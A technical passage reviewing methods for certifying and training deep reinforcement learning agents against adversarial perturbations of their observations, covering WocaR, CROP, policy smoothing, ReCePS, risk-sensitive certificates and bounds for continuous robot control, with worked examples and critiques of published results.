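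In the two-step example, with ε = 0.6 and a policy that switches moves at 0.5, the attacker can induce the wrong move at either position. A's ordinary value of 10 falls to −10 under the worst attack, while B's stays at 8, so B becomes the better choice. With ε = 0.4 the attacker can't induce a wrong move at either position, so A is worth 10 even under attack. The operator can therefore distinguish a risky state from one that the policy can handle.

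The operator is too pessimistic about policies that act at random. The policy that picks a move at random between 0.4 and 0.6 averages 0 under attack. If the set includes every action the policy might take, the operator gives −10, because it lets the attacker choose the outcome of the random pick. Liang and colleagues define the operator for deterministic policies, which avoids the error but leaves out policies that use randomness as a defence.

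### Why bounds give a lower value

Finding A_adv exactly would require exact verification at every training step. Liang and colleagues instead use output bounds to keep the same possible actions as the greedy test. This set contains every action the attacker can induce and perhaps some the attacker cannot.

Adding actions to a set cannot raise the minimum value over that set, so each application of the operator with the larger set gives values no higher than the exact operator would. The final values are therefore no higher either. In the small network, interval bounds wrongly add a2 to the set. If the worst-attack values of a1 and a2 were also 2 and 1.2, this error would lower the state's value from 2 to 1.2.

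If a program could do this calculation exactly, for every state and with the true transition probabilities, it would give a certified lower bound on the return. Unlike CARRL's certificate, this bound would cover attacks at every later step.

### Training with a worst-attack critic

Atari has far too many states for such a calculation, so WocaR trains a neural network, the worst-attack critic, to approximate it. WocaR-DQN, the version for deep Q-learning, uses three networks:

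1. An ordinary network learns action values with the usual DQN loss.
2. The critic learns from the same stored steps. For each step, the program finds the possible actions at the next state, takes the lowest critic value among them, and moves the critic's estimate towards the reward plus γ times that value.
3. A robust network chooses the actions. Its target combines the ordinary values with the critic's, and its loss includes SA-DQN's penalty on changed actions.

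None of this requires playing extra games against an attacker. Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-DQN takes 18 hours to train, only one hour more than RADIAL-DQN.

The weight on the critic stays at zero for the first 2 million steps and then rises to 0.5 over the next 4 million. The printed formula applies this weight to the ordinary values instead, which seems to be a mistake, but at 0.5 both versions give the same result. With equal weights, the combined value of A in the two-step example is (10 − 10)/2 = 0, below B's 8. Any weight on the critic above 0.1 gives B the higher combined value.

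The printed algorithm for WocaR-DQN would nevertheless choose A. Its target for the robust network is the reward plus γ times the largest combined value at the next state. At position 0, the ordinary network and the critic both assign the right move a value of 10, because the episode ends immediately afterwards, so the target for A is 10. The critic accounts for attacks after the next move, but the target is computed as if the agent makes the next move correctly.

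The problem would disappear if A first led through a corridor with only one way forward. The critic would value the corridor at −10 and the ordinary network would value it at 10, so the target for A would be 0 and the agent would choose B. The omission covers only one step, and it probably matters little in Atari, where an attacker usually needs several wrong actions to do serious damage. WocaR's general loss avoids the omission because it weights each action's probability by the critic's value for that action in the current state.

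WocaR also weights SA-DQN's penalty by how much the choice of action matters. The state-importance weight is

w(s) = the largest action value in s − the smallest action value in s.

Liang and colleagues checked this weight on a DQN trained for Pong. It was high when the ball was near the agent's paddle and low in a state where the choice of action hardly affected later reward. In the two-step example, the weight is 10 − 8 = 2 at the start and 10 − (−10) = 20 at either position, so training concentrates on the positions.

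The weight uses ordinary values, so it can be too low for a state that is dangerous only because of what follows. In the variation with action D, the weight at the start is 10.1 − 8 = 2.1, although an attack that begins there can reduce the reward by 20.1. WocaR-PPO, the version for policies with continuous actions, subtracts the lowest critic value instead, which would give 20.1 here.

### Why a learned critic does not certify

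The proof that the operator gives a lower bound applies to its exact solution, but the critic is a network fitted to samples and can err in either direction. The loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so nothing keeps the critic below the true value.

Even small errors can add up. Suppose one application of the operator changes the critic's values by at most δ at any state, and let D be the critic's largest error. Then D ≤ δ + γD, so D ≤ δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a δ of 0.1 allows an error as large as 10. Training doesn't measure δ, because δ is the largest change over all states and the loss is an average over stored steps.

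The stored steps also come from games without an attacker. A well-trained agent at position 0 almost always makes the right move, so the critic learns only from occasional random exploration that the wrong move lowers the reward by 10. An attack can cause a long series of mistakes that the agent never made during training. The critic's estimate is meant to account for the resulting shift in visited states, but the critic has to extrapolate because those states are far from its data.

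A further check could turn a critic into a certificate. If applying the operator lowers none of the critic's values, then none of them exceeds the true worst-attack value, because repeated applications can only raise them as they converge to it. But this check has to cover every state and use the exact transition probabilities, which requires the calculation the critic was meant to avoid.

In two robot simulations, Liang and colleagues found that the critic's output rose and fell with the reward under their strongest attack, though on a different scale because the training program rescales rewards. This supports using the critic to guide training, but users could not rely on its output as a minimum reward, and Liang and colleagues do not present it as a certificate for a trained agent.

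### Results at three brightness levels

Liang and colleagues tested the agents against three attacks at 3/255. The first was the usual ten-step gradient attack. The second, MinBest, takes a single gradient step to make the agent's preferred action less likely. The third, PA-AD, was the strongest in most of their tests. It uses an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which learns which action would harm the agent most in the long run, then uses a gradient to find an observation that pushes the agent towards that action. The table compares PA-AD with the ten-step attack.

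| Game | Attack | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Gradient | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong | PA-AD | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | Gradient | 30.0 | 33.2 | 31.4 |
| Freeway | PA-AD | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | Gradient | 1,176 | 1,176 | 1,214 |
| BankHeist | PA-AD | 489 | 508 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | Gradient | 20,678 | 38,576 | 38,720 |
| RoadRunner | PA-AD | 5,516 | 1,290 | 8,239 |

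In BankHeist, all three agents score almost the same under the gradient attack. Under the learned attack, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN lose more than half of that score, while WocaR-DQN still scores 754. That is 246 points more than RADIAL-DQN, with standard deviations of about 100. We would expect this pattern if WocaR had learned to avoid states where later attacks succeed.

Liang and colleagues describe WocaR-DQN's reward in RoadRunner under the PA-AD attack as 539% higher than RADIAL-DQN's. The arithmetic is right, but RADIAL-DQN's score of 1,290 has a standard deviation of 4,015, and SA-DQN did much better than RADIAL-DQN in the same test. The MinBest attack lowered SA-DQN's score more than PA-AD did, to 4,214. WocaR-DQN still did best when each of the three agents is judged by its lowest score across the three attacks.

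Each of these figures depends on the radius. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN were trained for a radius of 1/255, and their reported certificates cover only that radius. A certificate at 1/255 guarantees nothing at 3/255, because the larger ball contains observations that the proof doesn't cover. In Pong, SA-DQN was certified at every step for 1/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255.

WocaR-DQN's training radius also grows during training. When Li and colleagues trained their own copy, they stopped increasing the radius at 1/255, and they cited Liang and colleagues among the sources for their schedule. If the original also stopped at 1/255, the table compares three agents, each tested at three times the radius used to train it. A larger final radius would have given WocaR-DQN an advantage unrelated to its critic.

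At 1/255 the benefit is much smaller. Against PA-AD in BankHeist, SA-DQN scored 1,054, RADIAL-DQN 1,035 and WocaR-DQN 1,096.

Liang and colleagues report that PA-AD cut SA-DQN's Freeway score from 30.0 to 20.1 at 1/255, which conflicts with earlier certificates. Two papers, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Oikarinen and colleagues, had certified every step of SA-DQN's Freeway test episodes at that radius, and no attack within the limit can change the score of a fully certified episode. The agent, the processing of its observations or the effective size of the attack must therefore have differed. Li and colleagues note that the official WocaR code prepares the game's images differently from the code for the other two agents. The comparisons within the WocaR paper may therefore be fair, but its scores cannot be combined with certification rates from other papers.

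Liang and colleagues also compared WocaR with training against a learned attacker. That approach has no DQN version, so they used A2C, an actor-critic method, in BankHeist. Under PA-AD at 3/255, the ordinary agent scored 314, the agent trained against a learned attacker 757, and WocaR's agent 879. The last two scores differ by about one standard deviation, so the result mainly shows that WocaR can match this kind of training without training an attacker.

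### Later comparisons

Li and colleagues did not reproduce WocaR-DQN's advantage in RoadRunner in their 2025 retest. They trained their WocaR-DQN from the same starting network as RADIAL-DQN, for the same number of steps and with the same final radius of 1/255. The table shows scores under attacks of 3/255.

| RoadRunner, 3/255 | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 20,910 | 42,162 | 19,386 | 28,588 |
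| MinBest | 25,548 | 42,036 | 21,068 | 32,878 |

RADIAL-DQN scored about twice as much as WocaR-DQN under both attacks, whereas Liang and colleagues had found their scores almost equal under the gradient attack. WocaR-DQN did better elsewhere, scoring 20.9 in Pong under MinBest at 5/255, compared with 4.9 for RADIAL-DQN and −9.5 for SA-DQN.

These tests do not refute the main claim for WocaR, which is meant to help against an attacker who plans ahead. Li and colleagues did not use a learned attacker on the Atari agents, and both of their attacks are designed only to change the current action. The tests do show that WocaR's ranking against simpler attacks depends on the implementation.

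The attacks also differ between the two papers. SA-DQN's RoadRunner score under the gradient attack at 3/255 is nearly the same in both, at 20,678 and 20,910, but its score under MinBest is 4,214 in one and 25,548 in the other. Evidently, two attacks with the same name and radius can leave rewards that differ about sixfold.

Two papers from September 2026 place WocaR among the other training methods. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SA-DQN's family of penalties as a way to keep worst-case performance close to normal performance. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) say that the same penalties ignore long-term reward and that WocaR includes it. These descriptions are compatible because the theorem behind SA-DQN limits the loss of return, but SA-DQN's penalty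 treats each state separately and does not estimate how much an attack there would reduce later reward.

Andam and colleagues also propose Advis, a method that doesn't need the critic. It reweights games the agent has already played to estimate what a worst-case version of its policy would have earned. For each recorded action, Advis divides the action's probability under the worst-case policy by its probability when the agent played, then multiplies these ratios over the steps to get the game's weight. An action that is twice as likely under the worst-case policy doubles that weight.

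The products quickly become unstable. A ratio of 1.5 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about 3,300, and a ratio of 0.5 gives about one in a million, so a few games can dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues reduce the problem by using short stretches of play and capping large weights. The worst-case policy also judges whether an action is harmful by its advantage in ordinary play, much as the greedy test does. Advis therefore replaces the critic's errors with sampling errors and approximations, and its output is also an estimate.

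Andam and colleagues' most relevant finding for the Atari results is that, on simulated robots, the training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent often produced a weak one against another. So an agent can look robust only because nobody tuned the attacker to it. They trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200.

Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers of each learned type against each of their robot agents and reported the lowest reward. For Atari, they give one learning rate and one training length for PA-AD. Under attack with those settings in BankHeist, WocaR-DQN scored 754, RADIAL-DQN 508 and SA-DQN 489. A better-tuned attacker could lower any of these scores, which could change the order of the three agents.

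## CROP and later smoothing methods: certifying the reward of a whole episode

Bounds on a network's output at one observation give little information about the states an attack leads to later. Smoothing methods address this by adding random noise to the agent's observations and running many episodes without an attacker. A theorem then limits how much an attacker could worsen the resulting distribution of returns. This works because, when the noise is much larger than the perturbation, the agent receives almost the same mix of observations with or without the attack.

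*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses noise to certify single actions. It then certifies the return, either by searching over possible actions or by sampling noisy episodes.

### Smoothed action values

CROP takes an existing DQN and averages its outputs over Gaussian noise:

Q̃(s, a) = the average of Q(s + Δ, a), where each entry of Δ is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

The agent takes the action with the largest Q̃. Because Q̃ is an average, a narrow region where the network ranks the actions wrongly has little effect on it.

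To get a certified radius, rescale each smoothed value by the network's output range, so that q(a) = (Q̃(s, a) − V_min)/(V_max − V_min) lies between 0 and 1. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Wu and colleagues use the fact that σΦ⁻¹(q(a)) can change by at most the Euclidean distance the observation moves. For the runner-up a2 to overtake the best action a1, the two scores together must close the gap between them, so the action cannot change within the radius

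r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q(a1)) − Φ⁻¹(q(a2))).

In the small network, with σ = 0.5 and outputs clipped to between 0 and 4, smoothing raises a1's value at observation 1 from 2 to about 2.4, because some of the noise reaches observations where a1 is worth more. Action a2 stays at 1.2. The rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.3, so r = 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.52), or about 0.19. This is smaller than the ε = 0.5 for which linear bounds verified the same choice, because the smoothing radius is computed from two averages and a range, without using the weights. But smoothing works for any network that can be run, including Atari networks whose interval bounds prove nothing.

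A program has to estimate the averages, so Wu and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each observation. At 95% confidence, this leaves an error of up to 1.2% of the output range. Two actions whose values differ by less than 2.4% of the range therefore get no certificate. The error also limits the radius to about 2.25σ, however large the gap between the two values.

With Atari pixels scaled from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by one brightness level moves the observation by 84/255, or 0.33. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all agents, so the cap limits every radius there to at most 0.07. The certificates therefore don't cover an attack that changes every pixel by one level, which SA-DQN's output bounds covered at every step of its Pong episodes.

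In Freeway, agents trained with bounds tolerate much more noise than the ordinary DQN. RADIAL-DQN's radius peaked at 1.6 with σ = 1. On an 84 × 84 image, that radius covers a change of nearly five levels in every pixel. SA-DQN's radius exceeded 2.0 with σ = 4. The ordinary DQN did best around σ = 0.1, and its radius stayed low at every noise level.

In Pong, the radius is small while the ball moves towards the opponent, grows as the ball comes back, and drops sharply once the opponent has missed. This fits RADIAL-DQN's high score in the greedy test, which suggested that its uncertified steps in Pong hardly matter.

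### Searching over the actions an attacker could cause

Replacing the runner-up in the formula with the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on gives the radius at which each of them becomes possible. CROP uses these radii in a search that resembles the absolute worst-case reward of Oikarinen and colleagues, but covers a whole range of attack sizes in one run:

1. Play the episode without an attack. At each state, store the radius at which every other action becomes possible.
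2. Raise ε to the smallest stored radius, take the action that has just become possible, and follow the new path to its end, storing radii along the way.
3. Record the lowest return found so far as the guarantee for this ε, and go back to step 2.

Nothing changes between two stored radii, so the program can skip from one to the next. If rewards cannot be negative, it can also stop following a path once its reward reaches the lowest total among the completed paths.

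Like the absolute worst-case test, the search needs a deterministic environment that the program can rewind, and its run time grows exponentially in the worst case. Its guarantee covers only one starting state, but it holds against an attacker who adapts to what the agent does, because the search tries every action the attacker could cause.

Wu and colleagues limited the search to 200 steps in Atari and 10 steps in cartpole and a highway-driving simulator, and some runs still took four to five days. They also changed a game's scoring so that a lost ball counts as 0 instead of −1, which allows the shortcut for non-negative rewards. (The paper says this was Freeway, but Freeway has no ball, so it was presumably Pong.)

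In Freeway, the search guaranteed RADIAL-DQN 2 points against perturbations of 1.2 at every step with σ = 0.75, but only 1 point with σ = 1. In Pong, it guaranteed a positive score only for small σ and small attacks. Over a wide range of attack sizes, a gradient attack reduced the return to exactly the certified value, so no better guarantee was possible for those sizes.

The stated confidence is a weak point because each attackable state has a 5% chance that its sampling error exceeds the allowed margin. With N such states, the guarantee holds with probability 0.95^N, which is below one half once N reaches 14. Wu and colleagues argue that N is small because attackers can usually alter only a few steps, but their threat model lets the attacker alter every step. Reducing the error probability for each state to 0.05/1,000 would keep the joint confidence at 95% or higher for up to 1,000 states,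 and would widen the margin only from 1.2% to 2.2% of the range.

### Bounds from noisy episodes

Sampling whole episodes avoids the search and allows a random environment. The agent now adds one fresh noise vector to each observation, without averaging. If every perturbation has Euclidean length at most ε, then H of them, joined into one long vector, have length at most ε√H. Wu and colleagues derive two bounds from this. The expected return under attack is at least

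the mean return without an attack − √(2/π) × (J_max − J_min) × ε√H/σ,

where J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. The median return under attack is at least the return at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) of the episodes without an attack.

With ε = 0.1, H = 200 and σ = 1, ε√H is 1.41. The bound on the mean subtracts 1.13 times the range of returns, so it falls below the lowest possible return. The constant is twice as large as necessary because the proof uses the full range where half would suffice. The bound on the median is the 7.9th percentile of returns. After an allowance for sampling error, that is about the 740th lowest return in 10,000 episodes, which may still be a good score.

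The median can't be bounded when the required percentile is too low to estimate. With 10,000 episodes, this happens when ε√H reaches 3.4σ. Over the H = 500 steps that Wu and colleagues used, this limits ε to about 0.15σ per step.

Both proofs also assume that the attacker fixes every perturbation before the episode starts. Most realistic attackers are adaptive and choose each perturbation after seeing what has happened so far. Wu and colleagues say in an appendix that the method cannot be applied against adaptive attackers.

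### Policy smoothing and the attacker who adapts

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves a guarantee that holds against adaptive attackers. The agent also adds one noise vector per step. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, so the squared lengths of its perturbations can add up to at most B².

The usual smoothing proof, developed for image classifiers, compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centred on the true image and one on the altered image. If the perturbations in an episode are fixed in advance, the comparison is the same but has more dimensions. But an attacker who sees the agent's first action learns something about the first noise vector and can use it to choose the next perturbation. If the attacker shifts the second observation only when the first noise value was positive, half of the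 distribution moves and the other half stays in place. The result is no longer a shifted Gaussian, so the usual proof fails.

Kumar and colleagues repair it in four steps:

1. Random choices don't help the attacker. For any attacker who uses chance, some deterministic attacker does at least as much damage.
2. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, identifies the worst case. Among all events with probability p without an attack, an attack reduces one the most. It consists of the outcomes whose probability under attack, divided by their probability without one, is below some cut-off.
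3. In this ratio the environment's own probabilities cancel, because the same noisy observations lead to the same behaviour whether noise or an attack produced them. Only one Gaussian factor per step remains.
4. Given everything that came before a step, the perturbation there is a fixed vector, and Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. The proof can therefore move the budget of a later step to an earlier one without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this puts all of B on one input at the first step, which is again a comparison of two Gaussians.

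The reason it works is that the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of normal terms, one per step, each with a variance proportional to the squared length of that step's perturbation. An adaptive attacker chooses when to spend the budget and in which direction, but the variance of a fully spent budget always adds up to B²/σ². The guarantee is

probability under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

With B = ε√H, this gives exactly CROP's bound on the median. The bound therefore holds against adaptive attackers, although the CROP paper says otherwise.

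In the two-step example, the guarantee gives a lower bound on the expected return of the whole episode, which a per-step certificate does not. Suppose the agent always takes A first, then adds noise to its reading of the position and switches moves when the noisy reading crosses 0.5. The attacker can shift the reading by 0.6. With σ = 0.5, the agent makes the right move 84% of the time without an attack, and the theorem guarantees at least Φ(1 − 1.2), or 42%, under attack. A right move earns 10 and a wrong one −10, so the guaranteed expected return is −1.6.

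| Noise σ | Return of A without an attack | Guaranteed return of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.5 | −3.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

In this example the attacker can lower the return to exactly the guaranteed value in every case. All the guaranteed values are far below the 8 that B earns, so a designer comparing the two routes by certified return would choose B, though the per-step certificates gave no reason to. The table also shows that noise reduces the reward the agent earns. As σ grows, the agent moves towards picking at random, for which both the guaranteed and the actual return are 0.

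To bound an expected return with many possible values, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to the chance of exceeding each value and add up the results. They estimate these chances from 10,000 noisy episodes, and the allowance for sampling error can dominate the bound. The general inequality they use adds 1.4 percentage points to the probability of a bad outcome. If the agent won every sampled episode and B = 2σ, the theorem would turn that 1.4% into an upper bound of 42% on the chance of losing. An estimate designed for win-or-lose results puts the failure rate at no more than 0.03% after 10,000 wins, which the theorem would turn into a bound of 8%. In cartpole, where they could estimate the chance of surviving to each step separately, this kind of estimate gave slightly better certificates.

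They tested the method on cartpole, a single round of Pong, 250 steps of Freeway, and Mountain Car, a task with continuous actions. In the Atari games, the environment sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a winning sequence and ignoring its observations. They also attacked undefended agents with a method that saves its budget for steps where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. In cartpole and one-round Pong, the undefended agents earned less under this attack than the minimum guaranteed for the smoothed agents.

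An adapted attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allow, and Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack weak. They construct a one-step game that reaches the bound, so no better bound holds for every environment. Most games are unlike that one, though, so the bound may still be loose for them.

The certificate was of no use for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. The theorem has to hold even in an environment where a single early perturbation ruins all later rewards, but in Pong each round is nearly independent of the one before. If a budget of B is enough to lose one round, losing 20 rounds takes about √20, or 4.5, times as much, which the certificate doesn't account for.

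### Per-step and whole-episode budgets

Wu and colleagues limit the perturbation at each step, and Kumar and colleagues limit the total over the episode. The same number means very different things under these two limits, although the CROP paper calls the two perspectives closely related. The table assumes 200 steps and an agent that wins 99% of its games under noise with σ = 1, and it ignores sampling error.

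| Attack | Change per step | Total for the episode | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 spread evenly over all steps | 0.007 | 0.1 | 98.7% |
| 0.1 at every step | 0.1 | 1.41 | 81.9% |
| One brightness level in all 7,056 pixels at every step | 0.33 | 4.66 | 1% |

A certificate for a total of 0.1 covers one perturbation of 0.1 in the entire episode, or 200 perturbations of 0.007, but not a perturbation of 0.1 at every step.

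A certificate for a total perturbation of 1.41 is also valid for perturbations of 0.1 at every step, but it is more conservative than necessary because it also covers a single perturbation of 1.41, which a per-step limit would forbid. CROP's search avoids this by using the per-step limit directly.

The last row shows why whole-episode certificates are hard to compare with the Atari results for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. To guarantee winning even half of its games against a one-level attack, this agent would need noise with σ = 2, twice the full brightness range of a pixel, and would still have to win 99% of its games with that much noise.

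### ReCePS: reweighting the sampled episodes

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) look directly for the lowest expected return. An attack changes how likely each noisy episode is, which amounts to giving each one a weight. The weights must average 1, and a measure called an f-divergence limits how uneven they can be. The certificate is the lowest weighted average return within that limit. Finding it is a convex problem whose dual has only two unknowns, however long the episode. Mu and colleagues solve it with 1,000 noisy episodes, then use 10,000 new ones to compute a bound that holds with 99% confidence.

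The guaranteed win rate depends on the choice of divergence. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its noisy games and B = σ. Under the total variation bound, the attacker can move at most 38 percentage points of probability from wins to losses, which guarantees a win rate of 52%. Policy smoothing guarantees 61%. For Euclidean budgets, Mu and colleagues use hockey-stick divergences, which have an adjustable parameter. Its best setting also guarantees 61%.

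Mu and colleagues argue that their bound is always at least as tight as policy smoothing's, and they report higher guarantees in experiments, most clearly in Freeway at larger budgets. With unlimited samples, a valid method that uses only the sampled returns could match policy smoothing but not beat it. This is because Kumar and colleagues' one-step game can be extended to any distribution of returns. If the return falls steadily as one noisy input rises, a shift of B in that input lowers the chance of reaching every return level by the full amount that policy smoothing's bound allows. The sampled returns alone cannot rule this game out.

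The higher guarantees must therefore come from how the two methods handle a finite sample. One possible cause is a constraint in ReCePS that uses the lowest return. The bound is valid only if that value is the lowest return the game allows. A program that uses the lowest return in the sample leaves out rare episodes with even lower returns, which an attack could make common. Policy smoothing has to allow for such episodes, and the allowance grows with the budget, which would explain why ReCePS gives higher guarantees at larger budgets.

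ReCePS also covers budgets in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute changes. The printed formula for this case can't be right, since with σ = 1 and no attack it gives a distance of 0.32 instead of 0. A later paper gives the correct version, 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. The extension adds little for observations, because the Euclidean length of a perturbation is never more than its ℓ1 norm and so policy smoothing's guarantee already applies. In the example above, policy smoothing also gives the better guarantee (61% against 52%).

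The extension to attacks on actions is more useful. The attacker replaces a limited number of the agent's actions, and the agent defends itself by sometimes taking another action at random. Mu and colleagues certified cartpole agents this way, and more randomness made the agents more robust.

### Risk-averse certificates

An expected return can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to the exponential utility

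(1/β) × log of the average of exp(β × return),

where a negative β means risk aversion. For small β, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. With β = −0.6, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.43 instead of 0.5. The certificate has the same dual form as in ReCePS, with the exponential in place of the return.

The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Li, Panda and Xiang justify this by saying that the first perturbation affects everything that follows. This is wrong for real attacks. In the original two-step example, an attack on the second observation lowers the reward by 20, while an attack on the first does not lower it at all. The assumption is harmless for Euclidean and ℓ1 budgets only because, as Kumar and colleagues proved, no adaptive attack can be worse than a shift of size B at the first step when the noise is Gaussian.

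The shortcut can fail for other norms, although the paper claims to cover every ℓp norm with finite p. With one input per step, an ℓ4 budget of 1 allows a perturbation of Euclidean length 1 if it is all used at the first step, but 3.76 if it is spread evenly over 200 steps. The experiments use only the ℓ1 and Euclidean norms.

Those experiments compare agents trained with different degrees of risk aversion. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, risk-averse agents generally had higher certified returns than the risk-neutral one, especially at large budgets. The bound rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then dropped at −0.8. This happened even when the certificate itself was risk-neutral. Cartpole showed a similar pattern.

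A machine-replacement problem suggests why. A machine's wear runs from 0 to 10, and the agent decides at each step whether to repair it, which costs 2, or 5 once wear has reached 9. The best policy repairs above some threshold, and risk aversion lowers that threshold. The agent then repairs early enough that misreading the wear level rarely changes its decision. With too much risk aversion, it pays for many repairs it doesn't need. If it repaired at every step, a misreading could never change its decision, but it would pay 2 each time.

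The explanation is convincing, but the Lunar Lander results are weak support for it. The noise had σ = 0.05, and the budgets went up to 1, which is 20 times σ. At a budget of 0.3, policy smoothing's formula already reduces a 99.99% chance to about 1%. At larger budgets, a valid bound is close to the worst return the game allows, which is the same for every agent. The differences between agents at those budgets therefore probably reflect the lowest returns in each agent's sample rather than a real guarantee. In the machine problem, σ was 0.5, so a budget of 1 is only twice σ and the bound can still be informative.

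Li, Panda and Xiang also report no repeated training runs, so the drop at −0.8 could be partly due to chance differences between agents. *CAMP in the Odyssey* had trained agents for larger certified radii the year before Li, Panda and Xiang described their work as the first attempt to improve certificates through training.

### Sampling time and the policy that gets the guarantee

Mu and colleagues report that ReCePS takes 0.016 seconds per budget in cartpole, compared with 0.039 seconds for policy smoothing. These times cover only the calculation after the episodes have been played. On Kumar and colleagues' hardware, one smoothed Freeway episode took about 1.4 seconds, so 10,000 of them take nearly four hours. All the episodes must be played again if the agent is retrained or σ changes.

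At test time, policy smoothing needs almost no extra computation, because the agent adds one noise vector and runs its network once. CROP's per-state radius and its search both require the averaged network at every step. With 10,000 noisy copies, Wu and colleagues measured 2 to 9 seconds per observation, which is too slow for an agent that acts several times a second. Using 100 copies would be about 100 times faster, but the sampling error would rise from 1.2% to 12% of the output range, and few actions would have a large enough lead to be certified.

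The radius and the search apply to the agent that averages action values over noise, and the episode bounds apply to the agent that adds one noise vector per step. None of these guarantees covers the original DQN, so an operator who certifies the noisy agent and then turns off the noise to recover the lost reward no longer has a certificate.

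## Robot control: why continuous actions are hard to certify

CARRL, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN choose from a short list of actions, such as 11 changes of heading or the buttons of an Atari controller. A robot sets the torque of each joint to any value within a range. A program can still bound the value of any one of these actions, but it is hard to compare that action with infinitely many others and to prove that the agent's action stays exactly the same. Liang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that methods that compute lower bounds on action values "cannot apply to continuous action spaces". Smoothing can handle continuous actions because it works with the returns of noisy episodes and doesn't need a list of actions.

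### One action among infinitely many

A DQN has one output per action, so it cannot represent infinitely many actions. Methods for continuous control often use a critic instead, a network that takes a state and an action as input and outputs a single action value. For a fixed action, the critic is a function of the state alone, so the usual methods can bound it.

Suppose the action a is a number between 0 and 2, and the critic is

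Q(s, a) = 2 − ReLU(a − s) − ReLU(s − a).

This is 2 minus the distance between a and s, so the best action in state s is a = s. The observation is 1 and ε = 0.5. For a = 1, the input to each ReLU lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Both ReLUs have negative weights, so the lower bound on Q uses their upper lines, 0.5(1 − s + 0.5) and 0.5(s − 1 + 0.5). These add up to 0.5 for every s, so the guaranteed lower bound is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is also the exact minimum.

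CARRL's certificate works here too. A ReLU is never negative, so no action is worth more than 2 in any state, and choosing a = 1 loses at most 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. It loses exactly that much if the true state is 0.5, where the best action is worth 2.

With a realistic critic, the lower bound is easier to certify than the upper bound. Even if a search misses the action with the highest lower bound, the bound for the action it returns is still valid. The upper bound has to cover every action, including those the search did not evaluate. A program can treat the action as another uncertain input that spans its full range, but the resulting bound will usually be loose because that range is wide. In MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in the standard robot tests, a joint command typically ranges from −1 to 1, which is about 13 times as wide as the range for a sensor reading with ε = 0.075.

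Restricting the robot to a grid of actions doesn't solve the problem. With 11 settings for each of six joints, the grid has 11^6 = 1,771,561 actions. CARRL took 1.85 milliseconds to decide among 11 actions in the pedestrian task. At that rate, a single decision on this grid would take about five minutes. A graphics processor would be faster, but every further joint multiplies the work by 11, and MuJoCo's four-legged Ant has eight joints. The certificate would also compare the chosen action only with other actions on the grid.

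Zhang and colleagues bounded a critic's output over continuous actions two years before Liang and colleagues' paper. They held the state fixed and let the action vary within a small box. They used the bound to train a critic for an attack, not to certify an agent.

### Bounding how far the action moves

A continuous policy's output changes with almost any change in its input, whereas a DQN's action changes only when another output overtakes the largest one. If a joint command is 0.6 times a sensor reading, an error of 0.1 in the reading changes the command by 0.06. The action certification rate would therefore be close to zero even for a robot whose behaviour hardly changes, except in flat regions, such as where a command is already at its limit.

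Zhang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no certificate with a limit on the size of the change. If π(s) is the policy's action in state s, they compute a number U such that

‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ U for every ŝ in B(s).

The bounds used for action values also give a range for each joint command, and U is calculated from these ranges. If each of six commands can change by at most 0.1, the whole action changes by at most 0.1 × √6, or about 0.24, in Euclidean distance.

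Their two training methods, SA-DDPG and SA-PPO, keep this movement small. SA-DDPG is based on DDPG, which trains a deterministic policy together with a critic. SA-PPO is based on PPO, whose policy network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution from which the agent draws its action.

Both methods start from the theorem behind SA-DQN, which limits the lost return by the total variation distance between the action distributions. That distance is awkward to compute in general, so SA-PPO uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. For two Gaussians with the same spread σ in one dimension, the divergence is

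½ × (difference between the means / σ)².

If σ = 0.5 and the mean moves by 0.1, the divergence is 0.02, so the total variation distance is at most 0.1. The actual distance is about 0.08. The SA-PPO penalty takes the largest divergence within the perturbation ball around each state and sums these values over the states in the agent's recent episodes.

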